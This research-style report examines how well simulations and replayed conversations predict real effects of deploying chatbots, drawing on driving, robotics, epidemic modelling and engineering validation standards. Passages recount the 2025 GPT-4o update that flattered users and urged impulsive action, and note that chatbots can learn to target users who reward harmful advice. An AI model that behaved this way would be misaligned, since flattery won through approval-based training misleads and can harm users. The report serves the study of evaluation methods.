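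Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates of average rates in the weeks after release. A few extra turns are too few to show whether months of use change what people believe or ask for. The result also depends on who wrote the users' side of those turns. If a language model wrote it and its reactions were unrealistic, the extra turns might not help even if real people's reactions mattered a great deal.

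The way people use a chatbot also changes for reasons unrelated to the new model. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI adjusting the product. OpenAI warns that past traffic may be a poor guide after a new tool, a world event or a major product change.

Even old conversations gave usable forecasts. When the researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who have no access to private logs. But if a new ability leads people to use chatbots in a new way, old conversations contain no examples of that use, so replaying more of them would not help.

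Replay also covers only one round of the deployment loop. If the developer trains the next model on people's reactions to this one, replay can test the next model once it exists but cannot predict what the training will produce. A slow drift could then go undetected in every test. If some misbehaviour becomes 20 percent more common with each release, no single increase is large enough to stand out, but after ten releases the misbehaviour is about six times as common. Developers can catch this by also comparing each model with a fixed early version.

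### People in place of simulated users

Simulated users make it possible to test whole conversations. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, an AI agent handles customer-service requests from a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer has instructions, such as returning part of an order, and the benchmark checks whether the shop's database ends up in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these simulated customers are. They had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks and scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched these people. The index averages six scores: four for how customers talk and react, one for how they rate the agent, and one for how often the agent succeeds with them. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared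 with each other in the same way scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and they used less accusatory language. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. A person might ask for help with a return and give just a first name, while a simulator would give the full name, email address and order number at once. These differences make the agent's job easier. Its success rate was 63.6 percent with people and higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

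Better prompts don't easily make simulated users behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human did not close the gap either. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models were bad at following the task instructions.

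Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

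They also asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Their calibration error is the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated users at the same level:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|,$$

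where $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at level $i$. Among US participants, the error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The levels were simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent by design. The agent's actual success rate was 50.6 percent with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second, so the simulated average was almost exact for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. Even for the first group, the averages matched because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

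Part of the calibration error is probably noise. The researchers estimated each task's simulated success rate from only five runs, and an agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. People would seem to do unexpectedly well on the "0 percent" tasks even if the simulator were perfect. This noise can't easily explain the gap between dialects, because both groups faced the same tasks and the same simulated figures.

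Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of the simulated failures but only 24 percent of the human ones. With people, the main cause was the user's mistakes and misunderstandings. A developer who saw only the simulations might work on the agent's accuracy when the agent most needed to handle confused customers better.

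The participants in both studies were also playing a role and had no order or money of their own at stake, so real customers may be even more impatient.

### How agreeable users distort a loop

A simulated user who is too cooperative does more damage when the chatbot learns from the conversations. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot on the answers that users accept. Users reject a wrong answer with probability $q$ and a right one with probability $p$, and the next version gives wrong answers as often as they appear in its training data. Each round then multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

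$$\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If 20 percent of answers are wrong at the start, the results after five rounds are:

| Users | Reject wrong answers | Reject right answers | Wrong answers after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice errors | 50% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Dislike unwelcome truths | 10% | 30% | 47% |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A simulator whose users accept everything shows a loop that never changes. This is a false alarm if real users notice errors, because the loop would have corrected itself, but a false reassurance if they dislike unwelcome truths. Developers therefore need to know what real users object to, and can't correct for agreeable simulated users by assuming that reality is a little worse than the simulation.

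When one language model plays every user, the simulated users all share its habits. If they are all equally patient, nobody gives up and leaves, so the simulator misses any change in who uses the product. It may also lack the unusual users who reward harmful advice, whom a chatbot can learn to target.

### Measuring how well simulation predicts reality

Roboticists have a simple way to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in actual use. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a 3D-scanned copy of the same room. If model $i$ has a success rate of $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two:

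$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

A value near 1 means models that do better in simulation also do better in reality, and a value near 0 means the simulator is useless for choosing between them. The correlation was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 competition. This was mainly because models trained in the simulator had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, whereas a real robot stops when it hits one. The correlation rose to 0.844 after the researchers changed a few settings, but they chose those settings to maximise the correlation for these nine models, so it may be lower for new ones.

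The sliding robots illustrate a risk of training chatbots on simulated users. A flaw in a simulator may do little harm while developers use it only for testing. Once a model trains in the simulator, though, training can reward it for exploiting the flaw, and a previously measured correlation between simulated and real results may no longer hold.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the simulated rates are right. If a simulator adds 20 percentage points to every model's real success rate, the correlation is still 1. Developers could use such a simulator to pick the best of several models, but not to decide whether any of them is safe enough to release.

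The digital bank Nubank uses simulation mainly to choose which versions of a customer-service agent to test on real customers. Its developers simulate conversations with several versions, and only those that do well go on to an A/B test, where random groups of customers get different versions. *Screen Before You Serve* reports a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real scores across four versions that the bank had already deployed. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. This is weak evidence, because with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

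The simulated customers were not very realistic. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89 percent of real conversations, but in only 22 percent of simulated ones. The screen was still useful. For example, it showed that one open-weight model failed 35 percent of the time when looking up a card's status, compared with 2 percent for the model then in use. The developers improved the prompt and then tested the new model on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

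Using a simulator as a screen limits the harm from false reassurance, because a live test can still catch a bad candidate before full release. False alarms are harder to detect, because both live tests in the paper involved candidates that had passed the screen and so don't show how many good candidates the simulator rejected. Nubank could find out by occasionally sending a rejected but harmless candidate to a live test.

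### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

Research on self-driving cars has compared open-loop and closed-loop tests directly. In a typical open-loop test, the system plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The recorded car stays on the human's path whatever the system plans. In a closed-loop test the system steers, so a small error puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error may be larger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a system in situations an expert driver reached, while closed-loop tests score it in situations it reaches by itself.

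Distance from the human's path is a poor guide to how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop scores for seven systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation is negative, as it should be if a smaller distance means better driving, but one this weak among seven systems could easily be chance. The paper also cites a simple network that used only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, and matched the best systems of its time on this kind of test.

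The NAVSIM benchmark's open-loop score tracks closed-loop driving performance much more closely. It is based on whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight systems, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM, but came only fifth in closed-loop driving because its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly.

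Recorded traffic can also cause false alarms, because the other cars don't react. If the tested car merges in front of a recorded one, the recorded car drives into it, although a real driver would have braked. This may explain a strange result in *iPad* (2025), which compared 20 versions of a driving system saved at different points in training. Versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in the closed loop. All these closed-loop tests were simulated, however, so they don't show which scores best predict driving on real roads.

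Replayed conversations have the same limitation as recorded drives, but the driving results suggest that a well-chosen open-loop measure can still be useful. It should work best when the new system behaves much like the old one. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows why for neural networks that control machines. Deploying a network moves the machine away from the states in its training data. Near a well-tuned state, the resulting performance loss grows with the square of this shift, so half the shift causes only a quarter of the loss. If chatbots behave similarly, replay is more trustworthy for a minor update than for a model with new abilities.

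### A chatbot update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

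The update also passed the A/B test, which was a closed-loop test with real people, so open-loop testing was not to blame. The A/B test measured approval through ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Training and testing therefore both used approval as a measure of quality, so a model that learned to win approval through flattery would score better on the test as it got worse.

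An open-loop test with a grader that checked for sycophancy could probably have caught the problem, because flattery is visible in a single reply. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. A closed-loop simulation might have helped predict how training on users' ratings would change the model, but only if the simulated users liked flattery about as much as real users do.

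OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But separate tests cannot reveal the effects of combining changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A small live test is also less reassuring when a product has many users. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If flattery seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, 50,000 people would be harmed, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about one such person, who might well have given the model a thumbs-up.

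OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this even a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Replaying recent conversations would at least have exposed the new model to such requests before release.

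## Agent-based models and their own sources of error

An agent-based model avoids many of the errors of deterministic, mean-field and linearized simulators because it represents each person separately. Individual choices involve chance, people can differ, and they respond to particular neighbours instead of an average. Thresholds can emerge from these interactions without anyone programming them in. In the skills and adoption simulation, following individuals was enough to show that the average-skill model overstated lock-in.

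The extra detail can introduce error, because every kind of behaviour needs a rule and every rule needs numbers that may never have been measured. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how agent-based models became less popular in the social sciences after 2010. Critics complained that the rules often reflected the modeller's intuitions instead of data. Attempts to replicate published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

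### Several explanations for the same data

Suppose readers of a news app click on 50 percent of the political stories they see, and a year later the figure is 60 percent. In one agent-based model, every reader becomes more interested in politics. In another, half of the readers always click on 60 percent of the political stories and the other half on 40 percent, and the second group gradually leaves. Both models can fit the click record perfectly, but only in the first has the app changed anyone's interests. More months of click data would not distinguish the two models, but a count of active readers would.

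Larooij and Törnberg argue that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. A model with many adjustable parameters can also fit almost any data. Finding every combination of values that fits soon becomes impractical, since ten parameters with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, and each combination needs several runs to allow for chance.

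Some choices that affect an agent-based model's results are easy to miss in its code. In many models of opinion change, agents meet in pairs and one moves toward the other's opinion. *Bridging the gap between agent based models and continuous opinion dynamics* (Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram, 2023) compares two ways of choosing the pairs. An agent can draw a partner from the whole population and then decide whether to listen, or it can draw only from agents it is likely to listen to. When meetings are frequent and each has a small effect, an agent that would listen to 10 others out of 1,000 changes its opinion 100 times faster under the second method.

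### Updating everyone at once

The order in which agents act can even reverse a result. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. In 1992, the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated this game on a grid where each player played against its neighbours and itself, then copied whoever in its neighbourhood had scored highest. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. Another researcher took this as evidence that territory favours cooperation among living things.

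Nowak and May had updated all players at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the simulation on a 99-by-99 grid of players with a single defector in the middle, and changed only the timing of updates. With simultaneous updates, they got the same patterns. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, where a generation is the average time between a player's updates.

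A small example on the grid, with payoffs like those of Nowak and May, shows how timing has such a large effect. A cooperator earns 1 point from each cooperator it plays, including itself. A defector earns 1.9 points from each cooperator, and other pairings earn nothing. Cooperators fill one side of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator on the border plays six cooperators and earns 6, while a defector on the border plays three and earns 5.7. Every defector on the border therefore has a cooperating neighbor that earns more. If these defectors all update together, the whole row switches to cooperation, and the border moves forward and stays straight.

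If one defector switches before the others, the defectors on either side of it each gain a fourth cooperating neighbor and score 7.6. The highest-scoring cooperators nearby get only 7, so these two keep defecting. If the lone cooperator updates next, it copies them and switches back. Cooperators can advance in straight rows only if every cell in the row switches at once.

Later work showed that the effect depends on the grid. *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation* reports simulations of 10,000 agents, with results averaged over a wide range of payoffs. One of the games was the snowdrift game, in which the best response to a defector is to cooperate. On a regular grid, 60 percent of agents cooperated with simultaneous updates and 49 percent with one-at-a-time updates. When Grilo and Correia rewired 5 percent of the links at random, the effect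 reversed, with 59 percent cooperating under simultaneous updates and 63 percent under one-at-a-time updates. One-at-a-time updates also helped cooperation on the regular grid if agents sometimes copied a less successful neighbour. Huberman and Glance were right that timing can decide the outcome, but their result does not mean that realistic timing generally destroys cooperation.

Updating all agents at once and updating them one at a time are both artificial, since real people neither act in unison nor wait for everyone else to finish. In *Effects of asynchronism on evolutionary games* (2011), Grilo and Correia also tried updating only a fraction of the agents at each step. In most cases, the level of cooperation changed smoothly between the two extremes. Running a simulator both ways is a simple test of whether timing matters, though the true result will not always lie between the two.

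Huberman and Glance argue that social systems seldom have a global clock. Deployment loops are partly an exception, because users react at different times but a developer can replace the model for all of them overnight. A simulator should probably update users in random order and the model in a single step. It also needs to handle delays carefully. When Huberman and Glance let players act one at a time on outdated scores, more cooperation survived with longer delays. A developer who retrains on last month's logs introduces a similar delay.

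### Uncertain inputs in an epidemic model

CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, shows how much uncertain parameters can matter when a government relies on a model's results. It has 940 input parameters and simulates people who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020, its results helped shift British policy toward suppressing the coronavirus.

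Outside researchers later examined how uncertainty in these inputs affects the predictions. With advice from the Imperial team, they explored 60 of the parameters and kept 19 for the main analysis. They gave each one a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios.

In the stricter scenario, social distancing and school closures began when new intensive-care cases exceeded 60 a week and stopped when they fell below 15. Imperial's original report projected a total of 8,700 deaths under this policy. The average over the new runs was almost twice as high, and the distribution included unlikely outcomes with five or six times as many deaths. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the model could reach that number in under 200 days.

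Three parameters produced most of the spread: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. On their own, they accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. Measuring these three well would therefore improve such a model more than refining hundreds of others. However, the ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose, and they held more than 900 parameters fixed, although many of those, such as the vaccination settings, were irrelevant to the scenarios.

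Even these wide ranges did not capture the actual British death toll well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, and varying the 19 parameters could not make up for errors in the model's structure or in the assumed scenario. The original report had not claimed to forecast the number of deaths. Its main conclusion, that Britain would need several measures at once, depends much less on the exact numbers.

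The researchers could reproduce the report's results exactly with the original code on a cloud service, but not on a Linux machine.

### Agents played by language models

Since 2023, many researchers have replaced agents' hand-written rules with language models. Each agent gets a persona and often a memory, and the language model determines what the agent says and does. This seems to address the old complaint that simulated people are too simple.

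Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies to see how researchers had checked their results. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed human, and in 22 a subjective check was the only main form of validation. Fourteen used experts, crowd-workers or language models as judges. Most of the 35 drew their conclusions from a single run. None ran the sensitivity analysis needed to identify which assumptions drove the results, partly because these simulations are expensive to run.

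Simulated agents can be believable without being accurate. For example, whether a new ranking algorithm would make arguments on a social network more hostile depends on who replies to whom, how often, and what makes them stop. Judges who read the agents' posts can tell whether the writing sounds human, but not whether the agents respond to the algorithm as people would. Larooij and Törnberg object that even the more rigorous studies often compare the style of simulated and real posts, which has little to do with the mechanism under study.

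A simulator can also reproduce a real effect at the wrong strength. One of the reviewed projects, OASIS, simulated herding on Reddit, where an early like or dislike on a comment influences later votes. The agents herded more strongly than people do, an error that a check only for whether herding occurs would miss. In a feedback loop, the strength of copying can determine whether the system tips into lock-in, so a simulator with such agents could predict lock-in that would not happen with real users.

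Simulations of past events have another problem, because the language model may have read about those events in training. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can often infer which event a prompt describes even after researchers remove the names. An accurate "prediction" of a historical crisis may therefore come from memory, so it is weak evidence of how well the simulator would handle a product that hasn't launched.

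### Agents that vary less than people

Wu and colleagues worry mainly that language models tend to play an "average persona". In one experiment they discuss, people and GPT-4 chose numbers in a game, and GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers much less often than people did. They also reviewed 21 simulations. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half examined how much the agents varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

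In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person adopts a product once a certain share of the population has done so. In one example, these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent, and people with thresholds of zero or below adopt without waiting for others. If the standard deviation is 13 percentage points, these first adopters lead others to adopt, until almost everyone has. If it is 10 points, adoption stops below 1 percent. A developer whose agents had the right average threshold but slightly too little variation would wrongly conclude that the product, or a harmful habit, would never spread.

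Giving agents different personas does not guarantee that they will behave differently, so researchers have to measure how much their behaviour varies. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting this variation alongside the average, and checking it more thoroughly when the research question depends on it. If agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad group-level patterns. Some questions need little variation. For example, language-model agents have reproduced Schelling's segregation patterns even though they behaved fairly alike.

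Supporters defend these simulations for exploration and pilot studies, where mistakes do little harm because research on people follows. A researcher can try dozens of versions of an experiment overnight, discover that the instructions are confusing, and notice reactions that nobody had expected. This use is reasonable, like the bank's screening of customer-service agents before live tests. But researchers often also use a pilot study to decide how many participants to recruit, and the number needed grows in proportion to the variance. If the simulated participants' standard deviation is half that of real people, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the participants needed.

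Language-model agents can also represent things that simple rules leave out. Despite their criticisms, Larooij and Törnberg see promise in using them to study how stories and shared labels shape a society, since people notice social patterns, name them and react to the names. This could be especially useful for simulating chatbots, because they influence users largely through language.

### The case for simple models

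A model with a few equations leaves out most of what language-model agents can do, but researchers can solve it, check each step and work out which observations would contradict it. If the model fails, they can usually tell which assumption caused the failure. When a simulation of a thousand language-model agents produces polarisation, the cause could be the feed, the personas, the wording of the prompt or the training data.

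Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model agents suit realistic models of particular systems, because the agents are hard to calibrate. They also doubt that the agents suit simple demonstrations like Schelling's, because the agents are too opaque to serve as a simple explanation.

Simple models are also easy to over-interpret. Critics object that Schelling's model makes segregation seem natural and ignores structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. The model cannot show that preferences caused segregation in any particular city, or that changing housing policy would be useless.

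### Checking one model against another

Researchers can often combine the two approaches by building a simple and a detailed model of the same system. For some opinion models, Nugent and colleagues prove that the two agree if agents meet very often and each meeting changes an opinion only slightly. The randomness of who meets whom then averages out, and each agent's opinion follows a differential equation. The population can be small, because the averaging is over many meetings instead of many people. The proof requires the chance of listening to change gradually as opinions move apart, so it does not cover agents who listen to everyone within a fixed distance of their own opinion and to nobody beyond it. It also would not apply to users who change their minds completely after one conversation with a chatbot.

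Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey (2014), in *Noise Reduction in Coarse Bifurcation Analysis of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, make a similar comparison for consumer lock-in. In their model, agents repeatedly choose between two products. Each agent weighs a personal preference against the products' popularity, with a weight of $\nu$ on popularity and $1-\nu$ on preference. The preferences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\xi$. If there are very many agents, all of whom see the same popularity figures and always pick the option they rate higher, the share $U$ who buy the first product changes according to

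$$U_{t+1}=F\!\left(\frac{\nu\,(2U_t-1)}{(1-\nu)\,\xi}\right),$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. An even split always reproduces itself. A small imbalance shrinks if $\nu$ is below a critical value and grows if $\nu$ is above it:

$$\nu_c=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{\xi}\sqrt{2/\pi}}.$$

With the paper's value of $\xi=0.236$, the tipping point is a popularity weight of about 0.23. Below that, the market returns to an even split. At a weight of 0.5, nearly everyone ends up buying the same product, including most of the half who prefer the other one.

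In the formula, halving $\xi$ lowers the tipping point from 0.23 to 0.13. A simulator whose agents vary half as much as real customers would therefore wrongly predict lock-in in any market where the weight on popularity is between these values. Finding this with an agent-based model would require a new set of runs.

It can also show whether the order of updates matters. The agents in this model all choose at once, as in Nowak and May's grid. Because popularity always attracts buyers here, letting agents choose one at a time in a large market would change the speed of lock-in but not the tipping point. The order matters more when popularity puts people off, as when drivers avoid a busy road. If drivers all choose at once, most of them can switch back and forth between two roads forever, whereas drivers who choose one at a time settle into an even split.

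Avitabile and colleagues compared the formula with an agent-based version that had 400 agents. The two gave similar resting states, with some differences that the researchers attribute to the limited number of agents. With only 40 agents and some randomness in their choices, lock-in was long-lasting but not permanent. Some runs flipped from one product to the other over about 100,000 steps, a behavior that the formula leaves out.

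Agreement of this kind shows that the simplification is harmless for the question asked, but both models could still misdescribe real customers if they share a mistaken assumption about how people choose.

### Finding tipping points without a formula

Most agent-based models are too complicated for a formula like this, and running them is an inefficient way to find a tipping point. A run shows only the states in which the system settles, but researchers often also need to find the unstable states in between, which every run moves away from.

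Avitabile and colleagues get around this by treating the simulator like an equation. They choose an average level of purchases, create thousands of populations that match it, run each for 20 steps and average the results. If the average has not changed, they have found a resting state, whether stable or unstable. Otherwise, they use a standard equation-solving method to choose a better starting average. They then change one parameter slightly and repeat the search to follow a state until it becomes unstable.

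The method has to measure how the average result responds to a tiny change in the starting point, and random variation between runs can hide that response. With 10,000 runs, the average may have a random error of about 0.01, which becomes an error of about 1,000 when divided by a change of 0.00001. The researchers therefore use the same populations and random numbers for both starting points, and change only how much each run counts toward the average. For 40 agents, 100 runs weighted this way gave a clean estimate, while 10,000 ordinary runs were still too noisy.

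They then applied the method to a market with two factions that prefer opposite products, where the simple formula no longer holds. If the divide between the factions is sharp, each buys its own favourite and the market stays split. They made the divide more gradual, so that fewer agents had extreme preferences, and found the point at which the split becomes unstable. Past that point, one product spreads into the other faction and leaves only pockets of resistance.

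## Validation before a simulator informs a safety decision

An agent-based model can fit past data and have a carefully mapped tipping point, yet be wrong about the next product launch. Engineers who design medical implants, spacecraft and self-driving cars have faced this problem for much longer, and their standards are a good place to start.

### Scaling the evidence to the stakes

The best-known standard is V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under this standard, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be. There is no numerical pass mark, so engineers have to use their judgement. The 2018 edition, which is still current, covers medical devices, but its committee considers the framework general enough for other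 fields.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, on V&V 40. The guidance applies to physics-based and mechanistic models. An FDA webinar of the same name (Pathmanathan, 2024) divides the process into nine steps. The manufacturer first states a question about the real world, the model's role in answering it, and the risk of a wrong answer. Whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is a good question, while "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then chooses the evidence, decides how good it has to be, and justifies the plan before carrying it out. Finally, the manufacturer collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate, and writes a report.

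NASA (2024) gives more detailed criteria in its current standard, NASA-STD-7009B. A grid compares a simulation's influence on a decision with the consequences of getting that decision wrong, on five levels each. If the simulation is the only evidence, it falls in the strictest category even when an error would cause only a minor injury. NASA then grades the model on five factors and its results on six, from 0 to 4. It advises against combining the grades, so excellent code cannot make up for missing validation. The grades for validation are roughly as follows:

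| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough to judge |
| 1 | The model's design suits the problem |
| 2 | Important results match measurements from a similar system |
| 3 | Important results match the real system in a representative environment |
| 4 | All results match the real system in its operating environment, over its full range of operation |

A chatbot simulator would probably score a 2 if validated against past conversations with an older model, and a 3 if validated against a pilot with real users. It cannot score a 4 before release, because the operating environment includes users who have adapted to the new model, and there are none yet. NASA allows people to use a model outside its validated conditions, but the results must carry a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

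The European Commission requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to show that a simulation is credible before it counts toward approval. They must identify the most influential inputs, report how much random models vary, and be able to repeat any random run exactly. They must also estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model's structure, for example by comparing different kinds of model, and add a safety margin if the results are uncertain. These criteria date from 2022, and the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change them. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted its own rules for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation No. 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these also set strict credibility criteria for virtual tests and require manufacturers to keep monitoring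 their cars after release.

### Systems that react

The worked example in ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) uses a model to find the worst-case size of a knee-implant part for a fatigue test, and the model's prediction does not affect the part's strength. Pathmanathan points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes engineers will compare the model with new, well-controlled bench tests. The FDA accepts eight kinds of evidence, including data from populations, but its guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a language model that plays the user.

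Guidance is starting to cover AI models. Faegre Drinker's *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry* explains that the FDA's draft on AI in drug decisions again scales the evidence to the model's influence and the consequences of an error. NASA (2026) has added advice on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard. But a feedback loop can cause problems even if the model inside it meets every criterion at release.

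The European rules come closest to covering feedback, because they distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. However, the credibility criteria do not mention drivers who learn over several months that robotaxis always give way, or software later trained on the resulting traffic.

NASA requires teams to renew their validation records whenever the real system changes. In a deployment loop, the release itself changes the system, so a simulator that was accurate on launch day may need revalidating within weeks.

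Recommender simulators have no comparable standard, which Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) say makes them hard to apply reliably, in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*. According to Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, developers can use a simulator as a sanity check before they train the system on real data, or they can trust it enough to deploy whatever does best in it. Aouali and colleagues consider direct deployment too idealistic for now, because someone would first have to show that the simulator is good enough.

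For deployment loops, it makes sense to start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones, so that a bad simulator fails early.

### Naming the failure and checking the code

Before running the simulator, the developers should write down the decision it will inform, the failure they are worried about, how bad that failure would have to be to change the decision, and over what period. If no result would change the decision, there is no point in running the simulator. Writing down the threshold makes it harder to move once the results are in.

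The simulator should then reproduce cases with known answers. If the developers set it up as a Pólya urn with one ball of each of two colours, either colour's share should end outside the range from 25 to 75 percent in about half of the runs, or between 47 and 53 percent of them with 1,000 runs. If they use the Gaussian loop with 100 samples, the median variance after 69 generations should be about 0.5, while the average variance stays near 1.

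Validation also needs a test case with no feedback loop. If an app recommends articles by coin toss and ignores clicks, identical readers should not split into two lasting camps. A simulator that splits them anyway will also raise false alarms in other cases.

If a simulator fails one of these tests, its code has a bug or has lost its randomness, and later results are unusable until someone fixes it. Because none of the tests involves real users, they can show only that the code works.

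### Restoring what the simulator leaves out

The developers should next restore randomness, differences between users, nonlinear responses and user adaptation, one at a time, and check whether the decision changes. They can leave out a feature that changes the numbers but not the decision, such as one that lowers the predicted click rate from 70 to 68 percent when the company would launch at either figure. If restoring a feature changes the decision, they have to keep it and measure how strong it is in reality.

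Restoring features one at a time can miss effects that appear only when features are combined. In the cubic equation with its threshold at 0.05, neither noise nor the curved response alone moves the system out of its normal state, but the two together eventually do. Four features give 16 combinations, so developers with a fast simulator can try them all. If the simulator is slow, they should at least run the version with all four features.

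### Varying the model and matching several patterns

Each restored feature adds parameters, and many of their values will be guesses. The developers should give each parameter a plausible range and vary them all together, as researchers did with 19 of CovidSim's parameters. They should also vary rules that have no numerical setting, such as the order in which users act or how users choose whom to copy. If the failure appears in only part of the plausible range, the result is inconclusive, but it can still be used to decide what to measure next.

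It also helps to look for the smallest change to the best-guess assumptions that produces the failure. If a market locks in only when customers care five times as much about popularity as surveys suggest, that is much more reassuring than a single run without lock-in under the best-guess assumptions.

A simulator with many parameters can match one pattern in the data for the wrong reason. Ecologists try to prevent this by requiring a model to match several patterns at once, a method that Volker Grimm and colleagues described in *Science* in 2005 as pattern-oriented modelling. Suppose one in ten parameter settings reproduces a news app's average click rate, one in ten the variation between readers, and one in ten the rate at which readers leave. If these matches are independent, only one setting in 1,000 reproduces all three. In practice the patterns often overlap, so they rule out fewer settings.

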